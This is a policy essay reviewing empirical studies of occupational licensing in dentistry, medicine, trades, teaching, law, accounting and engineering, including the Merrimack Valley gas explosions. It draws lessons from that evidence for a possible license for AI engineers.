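*Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000), the best-known study, examined the teeth of young Air Force recruits. Recruits come from all over the country, and the military examines them whether or not they have ever seen a dentist, so their teeth reflect the quality of the care they received. According to *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the working version, the study classed states as strict if they passed fewer than 80 percent of exam candidates and did not readily accept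 dentists from other states, and as lenient if they passed more than 90 percent and did accept them.

Recruits from strict states did not have better teeth, but their dentists charged more. Moving from the lenient group of states to the strict group raised prices by 14 to 16 percent, and dentists in strict states earned 10 percent more.

*The Economics of Dental Licensing* (Holen 1978), an earlier report for the federal health department, was more favorable to licensing. It used data on naval recruits and found that untreated disease made up a smaller share of all dental disease among recruits from states with stricter licensing. When Holen measured neglect by the loss of all natural teeth instead, she found no connection. Not all her results were statistically significant, and a later study of naval recruits by Carroll and Gaston, cited by Anderson and colleagues, found little evidence that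 licensing rules affected oral hygiene. Some of the disagreement may come from the measures, since a recruit with ten fillings and no open cavities has no untreated disease even though he has had a lot of tooth decay.

Holen gives another reason to be careful about using exam results to measure strictness. In 1969 the failure rate was 57 percent in Nevada, 45 percent in Arizona, 35 percent in Florida, and zero in Kansas and Nebraska. She found that boards set higher standards where more dentists applied, and dentists applied where earnings were high. If so, some of the higher pay in strict states could be a cause of strictness rather than a result, and the 10 percent difference in incomes may overstate how much licensing raises dentists' pay.

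Studies of rules on which tasks each profession may perform have produced similar findings. A nurse practitioner is a nurse with advanced training who can diagnose and treat many common conditions. Some states require a physician to supervise nurse practitioners or restrict the drugs they can prescribe, while others allow them much more independence. Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, used insurance claims to compare the two groups of states. Stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16 percent. Where nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and physicians earned less, which suggests that the two compete for some of the same work.

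They found no evidence that the rules affected quality or safety. Infant mortality, one of their outcomes, was unrelated to whether nurse practitioners could prescribe controlled drugs, but this is fairly weak reassurance because few infant deaths depend on such prescriptions. A study of nurse midwives by Markowitz and others used outcomes that midwives affect more directly. As Anderson and colleagues report, compulsory supervision by a physician made no detectable difference to birth weight, length of pregnancy or birth injuries, but it did make a caesarean section more likely.

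Some evidence favors higher standards for doctors. Law and Kim (2005) scored each state from 1900 to 1930 on its rules for physicians, giving one point for each requirement, such as an exam, a four-year medical course or an internship. States with higher scores had fewer maternal deaths and fewer deaths from appendicitis. The appendicitis result is more interesting because the disease strikes more or less at random and its victims need a competent surgeon quickly. But Anderson and colleagues point out that the maternal figures came from only two years, 1920 and 1930, and the appendicitis figures from only three. With so few years of data, it is difficult to separate the effect of the rules from the effects of everything else that was improving in those states.

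### Who bothers to qualify

A demanding license may also discourage the wrong people. In the early 1990s, Israel received so many doctors from the former Soviet Union that its potential supply of physicians nearly doubled. Those with less than 20 years' experience had to pass an exam in general medicine, usually after a six-month language course and a six-month preparation course. Those with more than 20 years worked under observation for six months and then received a license almost automatically. *Doctors without Borders?* (Kugler and Sauer, 2005) used this rule to study 731 immigrant physicians sampled from a population of 6,754.

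Their model of the decision to qualify has two periods. In the first, a doctor either studies for the license or takes other work. In the second, everyone works. She will seek the license if

(wL − wU) / (1 + r) ≥ C/h + wU

where wL is her pay with a license, wU is her pay without one, r is the rate at which she discounts the future, C is the cost of studying and h is her skill. The left side is what she gains later. The right side is what she gives up now, including a period's pay.

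Skill can make a doctor more or less likely to get a license. An able doctor finds the exam easier, so C/h is smaller, but she can probably also earn more outside medicine. Suppose a license pays 10 and studying costs nothing. A doctor who could earn 2 elsewhere gives up 2 now to gain 8 later, so she qualifies. A doctor who could earn 6 elsewhere would give up 6 to gain 4, so she doesn't. She would qualify too if her ability raised her pay within medicine by enough, so the model alone doesn't show who gets a license.

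Pay data suggested to Kugler and Sauer that the less able doctors were the ones who got licenses. Licensed immigrant doctors earned 90 to 114 percent more than unlicensed ones. But when the comparison relied on the 20-year rule, which put some doctors on the easy route regardless of talent, a license seemed to raise pay by 180 to 340 percent. Both results can hold only if the doctors who got licenses would have earned less without them than the unlicensed doctors did. For example, if unlicensed doctors earn 100, licensed doctors earn 200, and a license raises pay by 180 percent, the licensed doctors would have earned only about 71 without it. Kugler and Sauer conclude that stricter relicensing may lower the average quality of doctors.

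I would not lean on that conclusion too heavily.

Kugler and Sauer's argument treats what a doctor could earn outside medicine as a sign of how good a doctor she is, but a young immigrant with fluent Hebrew might do well elsewhere and be an ordinary doctor. The larger estimate also applies only to people who got a license only because the rule gave them the easy route, and they may have gained more from it than others did. Most importantly, Kugler and Sauer measured pay and had no data on patients. Their argument is still a warning for AI, because experienced AI engineers have excellent alternatives to taking an exam.

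### Exam scores and patients' survival

Defenders of licensing exams often cite a different kind of evidence, the correlation between doctors' exam scores and their patients' outcomes. An exam would be hard to justify without such a correlation, but the correlation does not show that excluding candidates who score below the pass mark saves lives.

In studies that compare doctors by exam score, high scorers may get jobs in better hospitals, with better nurses and healthier patients. Even among doctors on the same ward, scores may reflect ability that the doctors would have had without the exam. Most doctors in these studies have also passed, and the difference between an outstanding doctor and an average one is weak evidence about the difference between someone who barely passed and someone who barely failed, which is the only difference relevant to the pass mark.

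A higher pass mark also forces some patients to find another doctor, as any license can. If some of them could not find one, any resulting deaths could cancel the gain, even if the exam measured skill well.

Israel's two routes to a license make a better test possible. Doctors with 19 years' experience had to pass an exam, while those with 21 years' experience, who are presumably much like them, did not. Comparing how the two groups' patients fared could help show what the exam added.

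The same reasoning helps explain why the results for midwives and dentists differ so much. A midwife who had never heard of disinfection could become much safer in a few days. Almost all the dentists who failed the Nevada exam had already graduated from an approved dental school, so excluding them removed people who were at worst slightly below their colleagues' standard. In medicine, there is good evidence that introducing a basic standard helps, but little evidence that raising it further does. A license for AI engineers would be a first legal standard, but most of the people it covered would already have years of technical training, as the dentists did. To improve safety, it would have to teach or enforce something that their degrees and employers do not.

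## Evidence from trades, teaching, law and accounting

Electricians are a natural place to look for the safety benefits of licensing, because bad wiring can kill people. In the best-known study, published in 1981, the economists Carroll and Gaston compared American states and found more accidental electrocutions where the licensing rules for electricians were stricter. The Show-Me Institute's *Electrician Licensing in Missouri* (2014), testimony from a free-market think tank, gives the usual explanation that licensing raises prices, so more people do their own electrical work.

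That may be right about some homeowners, but a comparison of states at one point in time is weak evidence for it. States differ in the age of their houses, the number of farm workers and the kinds of industry they have, all of which could affect electrocutions. Some victims touch an overhead power line while moving a ladder, which has nothing to do with who wired the house. A state might also have tightened its rules in response to electrocutions.

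The reported size of the effect is another reason for doubt. In *Licensed to Kill?*, Fung describes what appears to be the same study and reports that the seven strictest states had up to ten times the national average of accidental electrocutions. If strict licensing pushed half of all electrical jobs to amateurs, and license holders never caused a death, the amateurs' jobs would have to be twenty times as deadly as the average job nationally for the total to reach ten times the average. If only a fifth of jobs moved, they would have to be fifty times as deadly. Something else about those states probably explains much of the difference.

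### Electricians over time

*Occupational Licensing and Injuries and Death in Construction* (Kleiner and Park, 2010) avoided some of these problems by following states from 1992 to 2007. It covered plumbers and electricians, and Kleiner and Park published a fuller analysis of the electricians alone in 2014. They scored each state's law out of five, with one point each for requiring a minimum age or education, an apprenticeship, a written exam, a practical exam and continuing education. Over the period, the number of states with statewide licensing rose from 38 to 45, and the average score rose from 2.11 to 2.38.

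Electricians' injury rate also fell in those years, from 6.5 per 100 workers in 1992 to 2.4 in 2007. Most of the fall came in 1996, by which time federal regulators had introduced standards that reduced work on live circuits. Kleiner and Park used a form of difference-in-differences, which accounts for national changes of this kind.

Researchers found no systematic effect of licensing on electricians' injuries, deaths or time off work after an injury. But licenses issued by cities and counties raised electricians' wages by about 12 percent, beyond any effect of state rules.

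The estimated effect on deaths is imprecise. Each additional licensing requirement was associated with 0.06 fewer deaths per 10,000 electricians a year, with a standard error of 0.31. The average death rate was about 2.2 per 10,000, so the true effect of one more requirement could plausibly be anything from a 30 percent fall to a 25 percent rise. Licensing could have saved many electricians' lives without Kleiner and Park being able to detect it.

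The injury results are inconsistent. In the 2014 analysis, electricians in states with more requirements reported more injuries, perhaps because licensing brought more paperwork for recording them. The 2010 report described its most rigorous tests as showing some reduction in injuries. A practical exam was associated with fewer injuries but more deaths, which looks more like chance than an effect of the exam. Large effects would have been surprising anyway, since only about 10 percent of class time in electricians' training covers health and safety.

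More importantly, Kleiner and Park's data cover injuries to electricians, not to the public. If an electrician leaves a loose connection behind a wall and the house burns down two years later, the data will not include the fire. Licensing AI engineers would be meant to protect people other than the engineers, so the 2014 result is weak evidence about the harm that matters here. The 1981 study did count deaths among the public, but its method was too weak to show what caused them.

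Kleiner and Park also describe how licensing could make work more dangerous. A board may keep requiring an established procedure after someone invents a better one, and an electrician who adopts the new one early could lose his license. Their example is plastic wiring, which may need different precautions from copper. The risk would be greater in AI, where a test that was adequate for models a year ago may miss the dangers of newer ones.

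### Tradespeople hired online

Online marketplaces let researchers observe customers' choices directly. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues studied more than a million requests from an American website where people look for painters, plumbers and other home-service professionals. Several professionals can quote a price for each request. The customer sees their quotes and reviews, and a badge for anyone whose license the website has verified.

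Verification typically took about six days after a professional uploaded proof of a license, and the delay was close to random. The same professional therefore bid for work with the same license, first without a badge and then with one. Customers were no more likely to hire him once the badge appeared, but his chance of being hired jumped when he received his first review. The badge was worth an estimated $3 or so on a $200 job, and even that effect could be due to chance.

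Farronato and colleagues also surveyed 5,219 people who had hired somebody for home improvements in the past year. When asked for up to three reasons for their choice, half mentioned price and fewer than 1 percent mentioned a license. About 61 percent knew that the person they hired had a license, but roughly half of them learned this only when they signed the contract. More than a third did not know whether the law required a license.

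A license can be useful even if customers are indifferent to it. In the same survey, 53 percent favored licensing rules and 16 percent opposed them. Many people may not check for a license because they assume the law has already kept out anyone dangerous, just as few airline passengers ask to see the pilot's license.

To measure the effect of the rules themselves, Farronato and colleagues scored each state's requirements for 18 occupations by their fees, exams, minimum age, education and experience. One standard deviation on this scale is roughly the difference between the requirements for pest control workers in Oregon and plumbers in Rhode Island. Both must pass two exams, but the pest control workers must be at least 18 and pay $206, while the plumbers must be at least 22, pay $737, take five hours of classes and have five years' experience.

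With a change of this size, customers received 2.2 percent fewer quotes per request and paid 3.2 percent more, or about $8 on an average job. They were no more likely to leave a five-star review or use the website again. The published version, *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024), reports the same conclusions.

Unlike the estimate for electricians' deaths, this one is precise. About 48 percent of hires led to a five-star review, and the margin of error rules out an improvement of more than about one percentage point. But customers can rate only what they notice, such as whether a plumber was punctual and left the bathroom clean. They usually cannot tell whether he connected the gas heater safely. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they may have missed rare but serious mistakes and harm to people other than the customer. They also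 excluded places with no state licensing rules for an occupation, so they measured the effect of stricter requirements, not of requiring a license at all.

Stricter rules may also leave some customers without a tradesperson. *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?* used 21 million observations from a large website that sells customers' requests to tradespeople, and found that licensing reduced tradespeople's acceptance rate by an average of 25 percent. The customers they turned down may have found help elsewhere, done the work themselves or left it undone, and the reviews would not show any of these outcomes.

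### Teachers with and without a license

Teaching is the most studied licensed occupation outside medicine, partly because schools test their pupils every year. American states usually call a teacher's license a certificate, and public school teachers normally need one by law. But schools that cannot find enough certified teachers often hire people without the usual certificate. Researchers can then compare teachers with and without it in the same job, which they can seldom do with doctors.

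New York City hired more than 50,000 teachers between the school years 1999–2000 and 2004–2005. Of these, 46 percent had regular certification and 34 percent had none. The other 20 percent came through alternative programs, which put people into classrooms after a short training course and let them finish the certification requirements while teaching. *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?* (Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, 2008) compared the math and reading scores of these teachers' pupils in grades four to eight. It controlled for the teacher's experience and for each pupil's previous-year scores, family poverty, absences and other characteristics.

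Pupils of uncertified teachers and of Teaching Fellows, who came through the city's largest alternative program, did as well in math as pupils of certified teachers. In reading, the Fellows' pupils scored 0.01 standard deviations lower. The largest difference between any group's pupils and those of certified teachers was 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st.

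Differences within each group were far larger. The best quarter of elementary school math teachers raised scores by 0.33 standard deviations more than the worst quarter, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Kane and colleagues conclude that a teacher's performance in the first two years predicts later performance better than certification does. They suggest that schools be more selective about which teachers they keep.

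The city did not assign teachers at random, and uncertified teachers tended to work in schools with poorer pupils and lower scores. Controlling for last year's scores removes much of this problem, but perhaps not all of it. The Fellows had also passed a demanding selection process with a sample lesson, an essay and an interview, and fewer than 15 percent of applicants ended up in the program. Their results show that a careful employer can select teachers about as well as the state's usual requirements do, but not that anybody can teach.

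If credentials predict AI engineers' performance as poorly as they predicted teachers', a license would do little to help frontier companies decide whom to trust with a dangerous model. But the New York results concern only how well workers did what their employer wanted, so they don't show whether a license could make engineers more careful than their company wants them to be.

### Raising the bottom of the distribution

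The worst practitioners are the usual reason for requiring a license, but an average can hide the license's effect on them. Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020) studied the extremes of teacher quality in *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*. They recorded 37 requirements for teachers in each state from 1991 to 2007 and combined them with surveys of 26,280 teachers.

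The most able candidates may have better-paid alternatives to qualifying, as in Kugler and Sauer's model of immigrant doctors. Stricter rules can therefore deter both weak and strong candidates, raising the bottom of the quality distribution and lowering the top without changing the average.

The data support the first half of this. Among secondary school teachers, a one-standard-deviation rise in strictness raised quality at the tenth percentile by 0.14 standard deviations. The average rose a little and the ninetieth percentile fell a little, but both changes could be due to chance. The gain at the tenth percentile remained when Larsen and colleagues removed any single state or allowed for separate state trends. There was no detectable change among elementary school teachers.

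The improvement came from rules that made future teachers take academic courses in subjects such as math, English and science. Larsen and colleagues found no robust effect from teacher tests, training in teaching methods or background checks. A legislature that wanted to repeat this success with AI engineers would need to know which requirements work for them, and nobody has comparable evidence on that.

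"Quality" here means the selectivity of the college a teacher attended, measured by its students' admission test scores. This measure suits a study of who enters teaching, but it may be a poor guide to how much children learn. In New York, the typical Teaching Fellow had attended a college at the 68th percentile for math scores, compared with the 59th for the typical certified teacher, yet their pupils did equally well in math. Other studies find that academically stronger teachers get better results, so the gain at the bottom of the quality range may have helped some pupils, though Larsen and colleagues did not test whether it did.

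### Lawyers who skipped the bar exam

Most American lawyers must pass a bar exam after law school, but some states have let certain graduates practice without taking it, an arrangement called diploma privilege. Four states abolished diploma privilege in the 1980s. Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, used this change to estimate how the exam affected the share of lawyers whom state authorities later publicly disciplined.

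In their first ten years of practice, lawyers who had not needed to pass the bar exam were disciplined at about the same rate as lawyers who had. Small differences appeared after ten years, and larger but still modest ones after twenty, so a study covering only the first decade would have missed them. This suggests that the exam has at most a modest benefit. The differences may take time to appear because new lawyers often work under supervision, and some kinds of misconduct, such as stealing a client's money, may become easier once a lawyer runs a practice.

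Wisconsin still has diploma privilege. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* finds that lawyers who used it have the same rate of public discipline as Wisconsin lawyers admitted by other routes. Wisconsin lawyers also receive complaints about as often as lawyers elsewhere. These comparisons are less convincing than Rozema's, because the two groups in Wisconsin may have attended different law schools and may do different work, and states vary in how readily they punish lawyers.

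Public discipline is a poor measure of the bar exam's value, because the exam tests knowledge of the law, and a lawyer who steals from a client generally knows that it is illegal. The exam might prevent many bad contracts and missed deadlines that never lead to public discipline. The lawyers who skipped the exam also still had law degrees and licenses they could lose, so neither study tests what would happen without licensing.

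A licensing exam for AI engineers could have the same limitation. It might show that an engineer knows how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but an engineer who approves a release before those tests are finished usually knows how to run them too.

### A fifth year of college for accountants

Certified public accountants (CPAs) are also licensed, despite the name. Over several decades, American states raised the education requirement for new CPAs from 120 college credit hours to 150, in effect adding a fifth year of study. States adopted the rule at different times, so *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) could compare states that had adopted it with states that had not yet.

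Barrios found that the rule reduced the number of first-time CPA exam takers by 15 percent, according to the passage of his paper quoted in American Experiment's *Study finds increasing licensing requirements does not improve the quality of services*. The drop included both strong and weak candidates. Those who qualified under the rule were no better than other CPAs on the measures he could find. They left public accounting at similar rates and wrote about equally well, and he found no sign in their careers that employers valued them more.

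A required fifth year of college might fail to select the better candidates because it takes a strong student as long as a weak one, and the strong student may give up more pay by staying. A difficult exam is at least easier for the strong student. The extra year also favors people whose parents can afford it. *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor* (2023) reports that the rule reduced entry by 13 percent more among minority candidates than among others, and traces at least part of the gap to family income and financial aid.

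Careers and writing are indirect measures of an accountant's work. The public relies on auditors mainly to catch false accounts, and large undetected frauds are rare, so Barrios's results do not rule out a small improvement in fraud detection. But supporters of the rule would need to explain why an extra year of education made accountants better at detecting fraud without making them visibly better at anything else.

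According to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants?*, at least half of states have been creating routes to a CPA license that require less schooling and accept work experience in its place. They are loosening the requirements but keeping the license, which fits the historical pattern that states seldom repeal one. The changes will soon give researchers a second test, because they can compare accountants who enter by the new routes with those who did the fifth year.

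Evidence from accounting suggests that a credit-hour requirement for AI engineers could noticeably reduce the number of people entering the field without visibly improving their work. Lawmakers would be tempted to adopt one because credit hours are easy to specify, and a board can count them without deciding what makes a model safe.

### Counting the studies

The Institute for Justice's *Prior Research Findings* counts the results of studies going back to the 1970s and concludes that most found either no relationship between licensing and quality or a mixed one. The institute is a law firm that campaigns against licensing and sues states over it. It lists 29 entries with a verdict on each, and the verdicts divide as follows:

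| Occupation | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Health occupations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Real estate agents and brokers | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Accountants | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All others | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| **Total** | **5** | **9** | **12** | **3** | **29** |

The list does not look slanted toward the institute's case. It includes the midwife study, the strongest evidence in favor of licensing, and leaves out Carroll and Gaston's finding on electrocutions, which would have supported the institute. It also leaves out Kleiner and Park on electricians and Rozema on lawyers. Two of the twelve findings of no effect come from the institute's own studies. In one, judges scored bouquets from licensed Louisiana florists and unlicensed Texas florists and saw no difference. The other compared online reviews of tour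 guides in Washington, D.C., before and after the city dropped its exam.

Academic economists who have reviewed the research reach a similar conclusion. Farronato and colleagues write that findings of better quality from stricter licensing "are rare in the literature", and name teachers as an exception. Cox and Foster were also doubtful about many restrictions in their review for the Federal Trade Commission, a government agency that does not campaign against licensing. These reviews draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Farronato and colleagues also count Kugler and Sauer's work on immigrant doctors as evidence about quality, although Kugler and Sauer measured only pay.

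Counting how many studies find a benefit can mislead even when every study is sound. Suppose that licensing prevents a tenth of all failures in each of twenty occupations, and that each occupation has one study with a 30 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. On average, six studies will find a benefit and fourteen will report no effect. The chance that most of them find the benefit is less than 2 percent, and adding more studies of the same size would lower it further.

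The studies' results cannot be meaningfully averaged because they measure outcomes as different as maternal deaths, customer reviews and judges' opinions of flower arrangements. Researchers usually combine estimates by averaging them and giving more weight to the precise ones, but this method suits similar studies, such as twenty trials of the same drug. Only the six studies of health occupations in the institute's table measured deaths or disease. Airline pilots' mistakes can kill hundreds of people, but the table's one study of pilots measured flight delays.

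The rules differ as much as the outcomes. Some studies examine a new license, while others examine an exam, a fifth year of college or a few hours of continuing education, so finding "no effect" for one rule is little evidence about the others. How a result is labeled also depends on what the reader wants from a license. The institute marks an earlier version of Larsen and colleagues' work on teachers as mixed, but a reader who cares only about keeping out the weakest teachers would call the later result positive.

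Apart from the midwife study, few studies examine an occupation's first licensing requirement and also measure serious harm to the public, the two features most relevant to licensing AI engineers.

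## Engineers and public safety

Engineering looks more like AI work than any other licensed occupation does. Most engineers work in teams for large employers, and their mistakes can kill people who never hired them. The American license for engineers also exists specifically to protect the public. State boards grant it, and engineers who hold it are called professional engineers, or PEs.

The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) lists the usual requirements for a professional engineer (PE) license. A candidate earns a four-year engineering degree from an accredited program, passes the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, works for four years under a PE, and passes the Principles and Practice of Engineering exam. Students often take the first exam shortly before they graduate,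 so the process takes about eight years. Most states then require continuing education. Under their code of ethics, PEs must also put public safety first and take on only work they are competent to do.

A PE approves a design by stamping the drawings with a personal seal, and so takes legal responsibility for them. The PE must have been in "responsible charge" of the work, meaning that he or she made the engineering decisions or supervised the people who did. States require a seal for roads, bridges, tunnels, dams and the structure of buildings.

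The PE license is unusual because it mainly restricts who may approve engineering work. An engineer without one may calculate the loads on a bridge and draw the plans, provided that a PE supervises the work and seals the plans, whereas a person without a medical license may not perform surgery at all. A project with fifty engineers may therefore need only a few PEs.

### Why most engineers have no license

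Wyoming passed the first licensing law for engineers in 1907. Speculators in water rights had been calling themselves engineers without the training, and the state wanted "all the surveying and engineering pertaining to irrigation works" to be done properly. The American Society of Civil Engineers supported that law but otherwise resisted state licensing. It reversed its position around 1910 and published a model law. Licensing of civil engineers took about 45 years to reach every state.

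Employers largely opposed strict rules. According to Hur and colleagues, they accepted licensing on the condition that they could still use unlicensed engineers for most tasks. That condition remains in place as the industrial exemption, which lets engineers employed by manufacturers or utilities work without a license. The exemption fits Stigler's prediction that employers would resist licensing more effectively than scattered customers could. Frontier AI companies would have the same reasons to ask for an exemption, and a license that exempted their employees would cover almost nobody who builds frontier models.

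In 1995, 44 percent of civil engineers had a license, compared with 9 percent of electrical engineers and 8 percent of industrial engineers. In 2012, the shares were 31 percent for civil engineers and 9 percent for each of the other two groups. The 1995 figures come from the organization that writes the licensing exams and the 2012 figures from a household survey, so the different sources may explain some of the fall among civil engineers. Civil engineers are probably more likely to be licensed because they design public works and buildings that need a licensed engineer's seal. They are also more likely to work for the government or for themselves, where the exemption doesn't apply.

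### Pay, hours and the missing evidence on failures

Hur and colleagues scored each state on its education, experience and exam requirements, and compared the pay and hours of engineers in the strictest states with those elsewhere from 2001 to 2012. Engineers in the strictest states earned about 2 percent more, but the gap shrank to 0.7 percent, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, after adjustments for education, experience and permanent differences between states. Engineers in the strictest states also worked about 1 percent longer, which could be due to chance. In one test, a compulsory professional exam was associated with roughly 10 percent lower pay, but only Ohio and Arkansas introduced such an exam in those years, so I would give this result little weight.

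The study measured how strict each state's law was, not who held a license. Most engineers covered by the laws never get one, so the average effects could be small even if a license is worth a lot to the engineers who have one. Still, the results suggest that engineering licenses, with their wide exemptions, restrict the labor market much less than dentists' licenses do. If so, they also provide less of the deterrent Svorny described, in which workers behave well to avoid losing a license that raises their pay, since an engineer in an exempt job could keep working there without a license.

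The study did not measure safety, as it has no data on collapses, accidents, injuries or defective designs. None of the other research discussed so far links engineering licenses to failure rates either. The NTSB recommended that most states extend their licensing rules, but it did not compare accident rates in states with and without them. Hamilton (2019), in *Battling for Pipeline Safety*, made the case for the change to members of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the association of license holders, and she cited no such comparison. Someone may have made one, but campaigners for stricter licensing would have had every reason to cite supportive figures if they knew of any.

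The effect of licensing on engineering safety would be hard to measure. Licensed professional engineers (PEs) tend to do different work from unlicensed engineers, such as designing dams rather than dishwashers, so comparing the two groups' failure counts would mostly measure differences in the work. A better study would use difference-in-differences on one type of work, such as gas pipelines, comparing changes in accidents between states that ended their licensing exemptions and states that still had them. Even then, major accidents are probably too rare for the study to detect a modest effect.

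Without such a study, the debate relies heavily on individual disasters. Two are especially useful to compare because a licensed engineer had sealed the plans in only one of them.

### The Merrimack Valley explosions

On September 13, 2018, gas fires and explosions broke out in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts. One house exploded and its chimney fell onto a car, killing Leonel Rondon, who was 18. Another 22 people went to the hospital. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, and officials asked more than 50,000 residents to leave.

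Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of the energy company NiSource, supplied the area through low-pressure pipes that dated from the early 1900s. At 14 stations, regulators reduced the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about half a pound, which is what household appliances need. A small pipe called a sensing line connected each regulator to the gas main. When pressure in the main fell, the regulator opened and let in more gas. Each station also had a backup regulator with its own sensing line.

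The company was replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one. It laid the new main in 2016 and connected it to the system, but left the sensing lines of one station attached to the old main. This did no harm while gas flowed through both mains. Shortly before 4 p.m. on the day of the accident, a crew half a mile away cut off the old main. The pressure inside it dropped, and both regulators opened fully, as they would if the whole system were running out of gas. This sent high-pressure gas into people's homes.

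The crew had followed its instructions exactly, and the regulators had worked as designed. The mistake was in the plans, which didn't include moving the sensing lines, and the company missed several chances to correct it:

1. The field engineer who prepared the plans did not look at the drawings that showed the sensing lines. The company's electronic maps left them out, and he thought another department had the records.
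2. The department that maintained the regulators never reviewed the plans. Its signature on the review form was optional.
3. A construction manager wrote in an October 2016 email that the lines would eventually have to move. He signed reviews of the project before and after sending it, and neither time objected that the plans omitted the step.
4. The city's paving restrictions then delayed the project for more than a year. Almost everyone working on it changed in the meantime, and nobody had written the missing step into the plans for the new team.

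In 2015 NiSource had already warned its staff that damage to a sensing line could cause a catastrophe, but it required precautions only for digging within 25 feet of a regulator station. The crew was working more than 2,000 feet away. In 1977 a gas company in El Paso, Texas, had made nearly the same mistake, cutting off a section of main with the sensing lines still attached.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the company's "weak engineering management", which failed to plan, review, sequence and oversee the project adequately. The gas system's inadequate protection against high pressure contributed. The agency did not list the lack of a license as a cause, but it recommended that states end the licensing exemption for gas projects.

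### Would a seal have prevented it?

The field engineer had a degree in mechanical engineering and about a year's experience when he joined the project. He had no PE license and had not yet worked long enough to take the second exam. Massachusetts exempted utilities, so the law did not require a PE to seal his plans.

But two PEs, the field engineer's supervisor and the director of field engineering, had signed off on the project. The company required both to review the work, but neither checked every step. The supervisor told investigators that he didn't do so on every project, and the director said that his reviews were at a higher level. Neither sealed the plans, because neither was in responsible charge. Since two licensed engineers approved the dangerous plan as a matter of routine, the accident doesn't show what happens when a company has none.

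A compulsory seal might have led the engineers to read the drawings more closely, because they would have had to take personal responsibility for them. The NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), issued two months after the explosions, argued that a thorough review by every department, together with a professional engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission.

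This claim combines two remedies, and the review by every department looks like the more important one. The company had two regulator technicians in the Lawrence area with more than 45 years' experience between them. Either might have spotted the problem without an engineering license. Even a conscientious PE working from the same incomplete maps could have missed it. The NTSB repeated the claim in its 2019 report, but its formal finding about the seal was only that it would show that a qualified professional had approved the plans.

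An amendment before the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) came closer to addressing the problem. It proposed that a professional engineer (PE) approve the construction plans for gas distribution projects, and that the pipeline's owner give the PE all the records and earlier plans needed to judge their safety. Without those records, a PE who sealed the plans would have been responsible for the sensing lines without knowing where they were.

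Earlier accidents do not establish whether exemptions make accidents more likely. The NTSB describes seven others since 1969 in which high-pressure gas entered low-pressure pipes. Six of them happened in states that still had an exemption shortly before the Merrimack Valley accident. About 69 percent of states (counting the District of Columbia as one) had exemptions then, so nearly five of the seven would be expected in those states even if exemptions made no difference, and the probability of six or more would be about 30 percent. The laws may also have been different when the older accidents happened. The agency attributes three of the seven to mistakes by operators and three to outside damage to equipment, such as a bulldozer hitting a station, which a seal on the plans would have done little to prevent.

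The Merrimack Valley case supports independent review by someone who understands the whole system and has a reason to object. A licensing law could require this review, but so could a company rule that the staff who manage the gas pressure regulators must sign every plan.

### What governments did next

Massachusetts acted within four months, when the governor signed a law on December 31, 2018, that took effect immediately. It requires a PE's stamp on gas plans that "could pose a material risk to public safety", as quoted by ACEC/MA, an association of engineering firms. The state's Department of Public Utilities decides which plans those are and has since issued regulations.

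Other states moved more slowly. In October 2019 the NTSB (2019) wrote to the governors of 31 states, urging them to end the exemption for gas projects and asking for a reply within 90 days. It later corrected the number of exempt states to 34. NSPE counted 16 states with exemptions for public utilities, so even experts disagree about how to read these laws. CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* quotes an official's complaint that every state requires a license to cut hair, but most let people design a gas system without one. Critics of licensing also cite barbers, but they conclude that barbers shouldn't need a license.

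The NSPE's *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020) reported early steps in three states. Virginia's engineering board had drafted new wording for its law, engineers in Illinois were talking to the state's regulator, and Maine had set up a three-person subcommittee. New York's legislature was also considering a bill, but none of these steps repealed an exemption.

According to the same article, NSPE gave the investigators information about licensing and its position on exemptions, and the agency's policy followed from those discussions. NSPE's members would gain work from the change, but as with the doctors who backed midwife licensing, that doesn't make their argument wrong.

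Gas companies objected. APGA (2019), which represents publicly owned gas utilities, agreed that skilled people should approve plans affecting safety, but disputed that a PE license was the only way to verify their skill. In Congress, a bill named after Rondon would have required PEs to approve a range of work on gas pipelines. Hamilton reports that the Senate version was amended in July 2019 to accept a PE, a "subject matter expert" or another employee with the necessary knowledge. She pointed out that this wording would let a company keep using the same people as before.

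Congress passed a pipeline safety law in 2020 that included parts of the Rondon bill, but regulators have been slow to carry it out. The federal pipeline regulator's *PIPES Act 2020 Web Chart* (PHMSA, 2026) lists the resulting gas distribution rule as unfinished in August 2026. The agency proposed the rule in September 2023 and planned to publish the final version on December 14, 2026, more than eight years after the explosions.

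NiSource began requiring seals in January 2019, but only for complex projects. It argued that sealing every routine job would cause too much delay, and the NTSB accepted this. NiSource's list of complex projects includes pipelines that need a temporary bypass and mains with more than two connections to existing pipes. Somebody would similarly have to decide which changes to an AI model need a licensed engineer's approval.

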